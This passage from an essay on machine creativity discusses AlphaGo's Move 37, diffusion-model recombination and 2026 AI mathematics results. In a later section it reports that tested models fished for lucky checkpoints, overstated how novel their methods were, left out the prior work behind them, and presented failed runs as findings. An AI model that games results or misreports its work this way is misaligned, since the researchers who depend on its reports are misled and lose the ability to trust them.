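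Move 37's value is more doubtful, at least as du Sautoy described it. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, called the move decisive because the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. But KataGo's developer said that the move hardly changes modern programs' evaluation of the position, that other moves were about equally good, and that Lee's reply was fine. This is better evidence than the stone's usefulness later in the game. Move 37 was a good move, but it probably wasn't the reason AlphaGo won.

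Du Sautoy also had a better criterion of value, borrowed from Kant's idea of "exemplary originality", an original act that inspires others. By this criterion, the value of Move 37 depends on how it influenced human Go.

### What human players learned

Professionals soon began copying AlphaGo. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes AlphaGo's early invasion of the "3-3 point", which lies three lines in from both edges of a corner. Players had long thought this a poor choice in the opening, because the standard sequence gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges and gave the opponent less influence. At least one professional had already tried this in an official game. Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean player, won a tournament game with another of AlphaGo's new sequences.

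Shin and colleagues measured the change across 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. To judge a move's quality, they had KataGo choose a move in the same position and compared the estimated chances of winning after each. A human move that lowered the chance of winning by three percentage points scored 97 out of 100. To measure novelty, they found the first move at which a game departed from all earlier games and subtracted its number from 60, so a game that became new at Move 10 scored 50.

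Quality changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Novelty had been falling, as one would expect with more and more past games to repeat, but it also jumped after 2016. The researchers then compared the moves that first made a game differ from past games with all other moves, allowing for differences between players and stages of the game.

| Change or difference | Quality, in percentage points |
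|---|---|
| Novel moves compared with others, before 2016–17 | −0.61 |
| Improvement in other moves afterwards | +0.60 |
| Improvement in novel moves afterwards | +1.11 |
| Novel moves compared with others, afterwards | −0.09 |

Before strong Go programs existed, leaving the known path usually cost a player something. Afterwards it cost almost nothing.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the other 60%. It rose between Moves 21 and 50, where nearly every position is new and memorising the best reply is impractical, and even in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's recommended line. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the records, dating them just before AlphaGo's victory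 so that copied moves would no longer count as new.

This is good evidence that professionals learned something more general than a list of moves. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because the study compares periods and has no group of professionals without access to the programs. The researchers left open whether greater novelty caused the better play. KataGo is also an imperfect measure of quality, because players who train with such programs may learn to prefer the kinds of moves it rates highly.

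The study also does not isolate the effect of Move 37. Strong programs became available to players in 2017, and KataGo's developer thought their main benefit was probably quick and consistent feedback on mistakes. But the novelty reading of the objection is wrong about Go, because programs found moves that experts had overlooked or dismissed, and the experts now play better.

### Who or what deserves the credit?

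Move 37 is exploratory on Boden's scheme because people fixed the rules of Go and the goal of winning, and AlphaGo changed neither. *The Creativity Code* classes it that way too. The move would look more like a transformation if accepted professional style were treated as the conceptual space. Zhou Ruiyang, a world champion whom Baker and Fan quote, described a change in the players when he said that after AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore". AlphaGo itself never had a rule against the move, only a low starting probability that its search could overcome. Hassabis accepts a similar limit, writing that true invention would mean inventing a game as deep as Go.

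In a later Goethe-Institut interview, *The Machine that Unleashes Our Creativity*, du Sautoy was asked whether Move 37 showed the creativity of the code or of the coder. He replied that a human Go player would have deleted the line of code behind the move, and that AlphaGo's learning had put in a line "that no human ever would have added". Strictly speaking, no such line existed, because training adjusts millions of numbers that together determine which moves AlphaGo prefers. But he was right that nobody at DeepMind had specified the move or would have known to.

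That refutes the simplest authorship reading, on which a machine does only what people know how to order it to do, but not the fallback argument that Turing faced, which gives people the credit for setting up the process. Google itself took this view, calling AlphaGo "really a human achievement".

Du Sautoy also thought that whoever contributes to a data set is "definitely part of its creations". That view fits Move 37 awkwardly. AlphaGo learned a great deal about Go from human games, but it also learned from them that people would almost never play this move, which made the move harder to find. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used no human games at all. Du Sautoy told Penn that AlphaZero was "almost true creativity; something from nothing", and that it even had to learn the rules. According to Hassabis, though, it started with the rules, so people had still supplied the space it explored.

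The remaining condition is that the programmer can't explain the output. DeepMind could explain the procedure completely. It could also look up how often the search had tried Move 37 and how it had evaluated the resulting positions, as Silver and colleagues did for a move against Fan Hui. But nobody could extract a reason, in terms a player would use, why the network rated those positions highly. KataGo's developer doubted that anyone could put such a reason into words, because choosing the move ultimately depends on a general feel for which positions are better.

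If that is enough to satisfy the condition, AlphaGo's ordinary moves satisfy it too. They came from the same networks and search, and a routine reply in a corner is no easier to explain. The makers' inability to explain Move 37 therefore can't be what made it special, and only its surprise and value can distinguish it from the other moves.

Bringsjord rejected the example for a different reason. In the second of Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* transcripts (2020), he admitted that the developers of such "black boxes" don't know how the systems reach their results, which satisfies one of his criteria. But he argued that Go is "intrinsically easy", because we can define perfect play and know that an algorithm for it exists. He therefore saw AlphaGo's moves as problem-solving, not "genuine origination". He would be impressed by a machine that wrote the right sort of novel without using stored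 passages.

This adds a requirement that the 2001 test did not have, and it excludes too much. A program that listed every possible proof in order would eventually reach a proof of any provable theorem, so mathematicians also work on problems for which an algorithm exists in principle. Yet hardly anyone concludes that mathematicians originate nothing. An algorithm too slow to run doesn't explain how a person or a machine found the answer.

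### Du Sautoy's doubts

Du Sautoy did not apply his own test strictly. Maclennan (2020), reviewing *The Creativity Code* for the British Go Journal, noted that the book reaches no firm conclusion on Lovelace's question, although du Sautoy thought the test had been passed in music. His example was the Continuator, which listens to a jazz musician play and then improvises in his style. It uses a Markov chain, which records how often one note follows another in the musician's playing and chooses new notes accordingly. Its programmer could easily explain this process. Du Sautoy told Penn that the musician said he recognised the result as "my world". The Continuator surprised the musician and gave him ideas, but it fails the condition about explanation and probably the extra step as well.

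Du Sautoy also doubted that any machine was creative yet. The Spectator's *A computer will never write the Brandenburg Concertos* (2019) quotes his conclusion that all the creativity in machines is "initiated and driven by the human code". "Human code" is his name for how the human mind works. He told New Humanist (2019) that machine creativity would come only when a machine wanted to express what it is like to be a machine. He saw no reason why machines could not become conscious, but thought this might take a long evolution.

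This is a version of the consciousness argument on Boden's list, and it is hard to reconcile with his calling Move 37 "incredibly creative". The most charitable reading is that he used "creative" in two senses, one for a result and one for a being that wants to share its inner life. If so, his test can identify creative results, but no amount of surprising output would show that a machine is creative in the second sense.

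Reviewers objected more to du Sautoy's gloom than to the test. He had written that it felt almost pointless to aspire to be Go world champion when a machine would always win. The Spectator's reviewer answered that chess programs had been unbeatable for more than a decade, yet people still wanted to dethrone Magnus Carlsen. Du Sautoy was more cheerful in the Goethe-Institut interview, where he described AI mainly as a tool. He also said that machine-written text became incoherent after about 350 words, which is no longer true.

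### The Lovelace Effect

In *The Lovelace Effect*, Natale and Henrickson (2022) proposed asking when people see a machine as original and creative, rather than whether it really originates anything. They called cases where people see a machine this way the Lovelace Effect.

Their main case is AICAN, an image-making system built by the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal and his collaborators at Rutgers University. One network generates images, and another compares them with a training set of 80,000 images representing five centuries of Western art. Elgammal wanted AICAN to learn the style of these works without imitating them too closely. In 2019 a gallery in Chelsea, New York, gave it a solo exhibition, *Faceless Portraits Transcending Time*.

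Natale and Henrickson examined how the exhibition presented the pictures. Several had wooden frames, and they had titles such as *Faceless Portrait of a Merchant*. An artist's statement mentioned mortality and the algorithm's "imagination", and the publicity listed AICAN and Elgammal as collaborators. Prints sold for $6,000 to $18,000. Elgammal noted that people had been slower to accept the images as art when he showed them at technology venues.

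This is a close reading of public documents, not an experiment, so it can't show how much each of these things mattered. AICAN's developers also reported that gallery visitors who did not know a computer had made the pictures responded very positively. Talk of a machine artist can't explain that response, but the gallery setting or the pictures themselves might. Natale and Henrickson concluded that creativity can be defined only in relation to the people who perceive it. But judgements influenced by presentation can still be right or wrong, so their case supports only the weaker claim that presentation affects whether people call a machine creative.

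They made a similar point about AlphaGo. A person sat opposite Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones, which made it easier to see the program as a player like him. This may have added to the drama of Move 37, but it didn't affect the result. Go is unusual in that success doesn't depend on an audience, whereas the surprise and most of the value of a picture or a poem come from its audience.

Any test based on surprise has the problem that its result depends on the observer as well as the machine. AlphaGo's Move 37 astonished professionals in 2016, but a player who has trained with KataGo might find the same move fairly natural. Observers can disagree even at a single performance. Du Sautoy told the Goethe-Institut about a concert at the Barbican in London where an AI system had filled gaps in Bach's *English Suites*. The audience found it hard to hear where Bach stopped and the machine began, but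 the harpsichordist said he could tell exactly, partly because the machine's passages were too hard to play.

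## Whether generative models originate anything

AlphaGo learned its moves in training, but its makers wrote down the rules of Go and what counts as winning. The makers of a language model, a generative model that produces text, write down no rules of writing. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers. For each passage in a huge collection of text, the network gives a probability for every word that might come next, and the training program slightly changes the numbers to make the actual next word more likely. The trained network writes by repeatedly picking a likely word and adding it to the passage. Its makers usually then train it further on people's rankings of alternative answers.

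Nobody wrote the rules a generative model follows when it rhymes a couplet, so defenders of the authorship reading can't credit those rules to a programmer, as they could with Cohen's drawing program. Some now credit the people who produced the training data, and say that the model only recombines their work. Others credit the model's users, because they supply the question and the purpose, and judge the output.

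### Recombining the training data

The computer scientists Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, quoted Lovelace and then judged language models by Boden's criteria. They accepted that the output was valuable but expected little novelty, because a model that continues a text such as "I wrote a new poem this morning:" in a likely way stays close to what people have already written after such words. Anything very unusual would be an accident, or the achievement of a user whose prompt put the model in an unusual situation. They concluded that such models were capable of combinational or exploratory creativity at most, and that the training methods of the time could not produce transformational creativity. Further training on human preferences didn't help, because it made the text less varied.

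This was a reasonable description of the chatbots of 2023, but the argument from training is weaker than it looks. A long text can be new as a whole even if each word is likely given the words before it. The argument also applies to imitation, which need not be all of a model's training. AlphaGo began by imitating human players, and further training and search led it to Move 37. Franceschelli and Musolesi themselves allowed that other kinds of training might let a model drop the rules it had learned and form new ones.

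*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) gives a much more exact account of what recombination involves for pictures. It starts from a puzzle about diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. During training, the program adds random noise to pictures, and the network learns how to change each pixel to move back towards a real picture. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and makes many small corrections.

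For a finite training set, one can write down the best possible correction. Let x be the noisy picture, yᵢ a training picture (scaled to suit the noise level) and Wᵢ the probability that x is a noisy version of yᵢ. The correction is proportional to

Σᵢ Wᵢ(yᵢ − x)

Every training picture pulls the noisy image towards itself, and the pictures more likely to be its source pull harder. As the image approaches one of them, that picture becomes a likelier source and its pull strengthens, until the others no longer matter and the process ends in a copy. A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training set, so any originality has to come from a failure to learn the task perfectly.

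Kamb and Ganguli traced the failure to two features of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. The network corrects each pixel using only a small patch around it, and it treats a patch in much the same way wherever it lies in the picture. Each patch therefore moves towards the training patch it most resembles, which can come from any picture and almost any position. Distant parts of the image end up matching different training patches, so the whole image is a mosaic.

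Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and uses patches of three pixels by three. The only condition on a finished image is that every pixel matches the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition because six of the nine pixels in each patch match the centre, but stripes one pixel wide don't, because only three match. A system trained only on two single-colour pictures can therefore produce stripes, along with a vast number of other patterns.

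To test the theory, they gave it and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting images, which were small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. The median r², which would be 1 for a perfect match, was between about 0.9 and 0.96, although they had fitted only the patch size at each stage to the networks. The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so the correction in one part of the image does not depend on how many legs there are elsewhere. The match was weaker, with a median r² of 0.77, for a network with *attention*, which lets distant parts of an image affect one another. This network often turned the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object.

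The recombination charge is literally true of these small networks, but it doesn't support the novelty reading, because the mosaics can be far from every training picture. It better supports the authorship reading, since every patch comes from somebody's picture. The networks would also fail the Lovelace Test, because someone can now explain each of their images. But the theory doesn't cover text, and the result for attention suggests that the theory captures only part of what larger image models do.

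Combining patches of pixels is also much easier than what Boden meant by combinational creativity. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she considered combination the hardest of her three kinds of creativity for AI. A program can put any two ideas side by side, but it needs a rich store of knowledge about the world to find a pair worth joining, such as that sleep restores people and that knitters mend sleeves. Language models acquire much of this knowledge from their training text and can join almost any two topics on request, so combination is now probably the easiest of the three.

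Franceschelli and Musolesi attributed the surprise of poems about mathematical theories to the user who asked for them. That is fair when the user chooses the combination, but it doesn't fit a result from May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. The model had made that connection, although people substantially improved on the result within weeks.

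Models do much worse on some other kinds of invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described a test in which the research group Epoch AI had two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, try to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. That method came from a human-written paper that neither model had seen.

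On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gains. The figure was 15% after allowing for how much the method slowed training and excluding gains from outside the task's scope, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. It reran nearly identical experiments "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and reported the lucky results as progress. Both write-ups exaggerated how novel their methods were and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them. The newer GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper in training, scored highest on the same test by partly rebuilding the published method, again without saying so.

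The test used only one target, a successful published method, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fall short of that standard too. But the failure to mention earlier work matters for credit, because we can't judge what a model has added to its sources when its account leaves them out.

### The mathematics of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math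 problems* (2026) that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and that each took about three hours of ordinary computing on average.

Before this release, the recombination charge was easy to defend in mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, judged that even the most impressive AI results had only applied known techniques. It described developing new theory as a significant step still to come.

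Some of the October results still fit that description. One concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing region. The paper contains a new sieve (a tool for counting numbers of a particular kind), but presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues call the result's significance unprecedented, but they quote a verdict of "nothing much", with a question mark, on its originality. Mathematicians don't normally hold a lack of originality against a proof. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens with Alex Kontorovich's reaction: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal".

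In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer wrote that the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" used a favourite trick of his, one of his papers and another mathematician's extension of his work. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". He deserves credit for the trick, but by the usual standards of mathematics, whoever sees that it solves two unrelated problems deserves credit for that. If the person who extended his work originated something, it is hard to see why using existing material should rule out the model.

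The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a better example of a new technique. OpenAI's model produced it, and Lean has checked it. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, meaning there is almost certainly no efficient way to do it. Proofs in this area often rewrite a possible solution in a redundant form, called a code, so that a test can catch a false one by reading only a few symbols.

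Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, texted her husband her first impressions, which Aaronson (2026) published in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the two familiar ones, and called it "some alien craziness". She had expected a proof to use a more natural code, and still thought such a proof might exist. She formed these impressions in one evening and found the paper almost unreadable, but few people know the field's existing codes better than she does.

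So a model can produce more than rearranged techniques. As with Boden's musical examples, whether this counts as transformational depends on which space we mean. The model did not change the rules of mathematical proof. But if the space is the set of codes that complexity theorists knew how to use, the model added something new to it, which Franceschelli and Musolesi thought the models of 2023 couldn't do.

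### Who supplies the question and the judgement

Franceschelli and Musolesi also argued that a language model has no intention to write and can deal only with "presented" problems, which somebody else has posed. Boden had made a similar complaint about BACON, whose programmers supplied its questions. The objection also seems to apply to the October results, since OpenAI gave the model its problems.

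But posing a problem and solving it earn separate credit. Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, and if Moshkovitz had proved it, nobody would have credited Khot with the proof. BACON is different because its programmers also told it what kind of answer to look for. The people who posed the October problems sometimes expected the wrong answer. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer with access to a suitable source of yes-or-no answers could efficiently carry out any given quantum operation. The model proved that such a computer could, though most experts expected that it couldn't.

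The remaining objection is that the model did only part of a mathematician's work. Finding a question worth years of other people's time is a rare achievement, and solving 372 existing problems is no evidence that a model can do it.

People also supplied the purpose, though not everyone concerned shared it. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson imagined G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked *him* to prove his bizarre identities. He meant that open problems belong to anyone who can solve them. But Ramanujan wanted to prove his identities, whereas it was OpenAI that wanted to see the model's open problems solved. If originating something requires wanting to do it, no number of theorems will settle whether the model originated anything, because that requirement is close to the consciousness argument.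 Still, we don't usually check a mathematician's motives before we call a proof original, and someone who proves a theorem only because an employer demands it has still proved it.

Lean can check that a proof is correct, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the original question, which for the zeta function means reading nine lines. Understanding the proof takes far longer. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and she used another AI model to collect claims scattered across the text. Delacroix holds that originality has to stay intelligible to the people it challenges, and by that standard a proof like this isn't yet a full success. But obscurity is a fault of exposition,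 and human mathematicians have published obscure proofs too.

Moshkovitz imagined a future that would be "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas that AI could help check and implement". This leaves the vision to people, even though Moshkovitz had just described a new code that no person had thought of. Tests of ordinary research work give better support for this division of labour. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

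In an earlier round of these tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The data were new and, in a way, surprising, but they were worthless, and Astra did not detect this.

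Boden argued that a program that appears creative must be able, to some extent, to judge its own work. In mathematics a proof checker can do much of that judging, which may explain why models do so well there and so badly on Epoch AI's tests. Hong and colleagues also found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. The comparison between the mathematical results and Epoch AI's is imperfect, because OpenAI's mathematical model is unreleased and Epoch AI tested other models. The AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, raised the possibility that the October system cleverly exploits Lean and artificial training data and doesn't generalize beyond fields where a computer can check the answer. If he is right, the proofs are no less original, but people would still have to do the judging in almost every other field.

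Marcus also complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its procedure. This matters to the authorship reading because a person whose prompt suggests a line of attack could deserve a share of the credit, while one who only states the problem and asks for a proof contributes very little. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.
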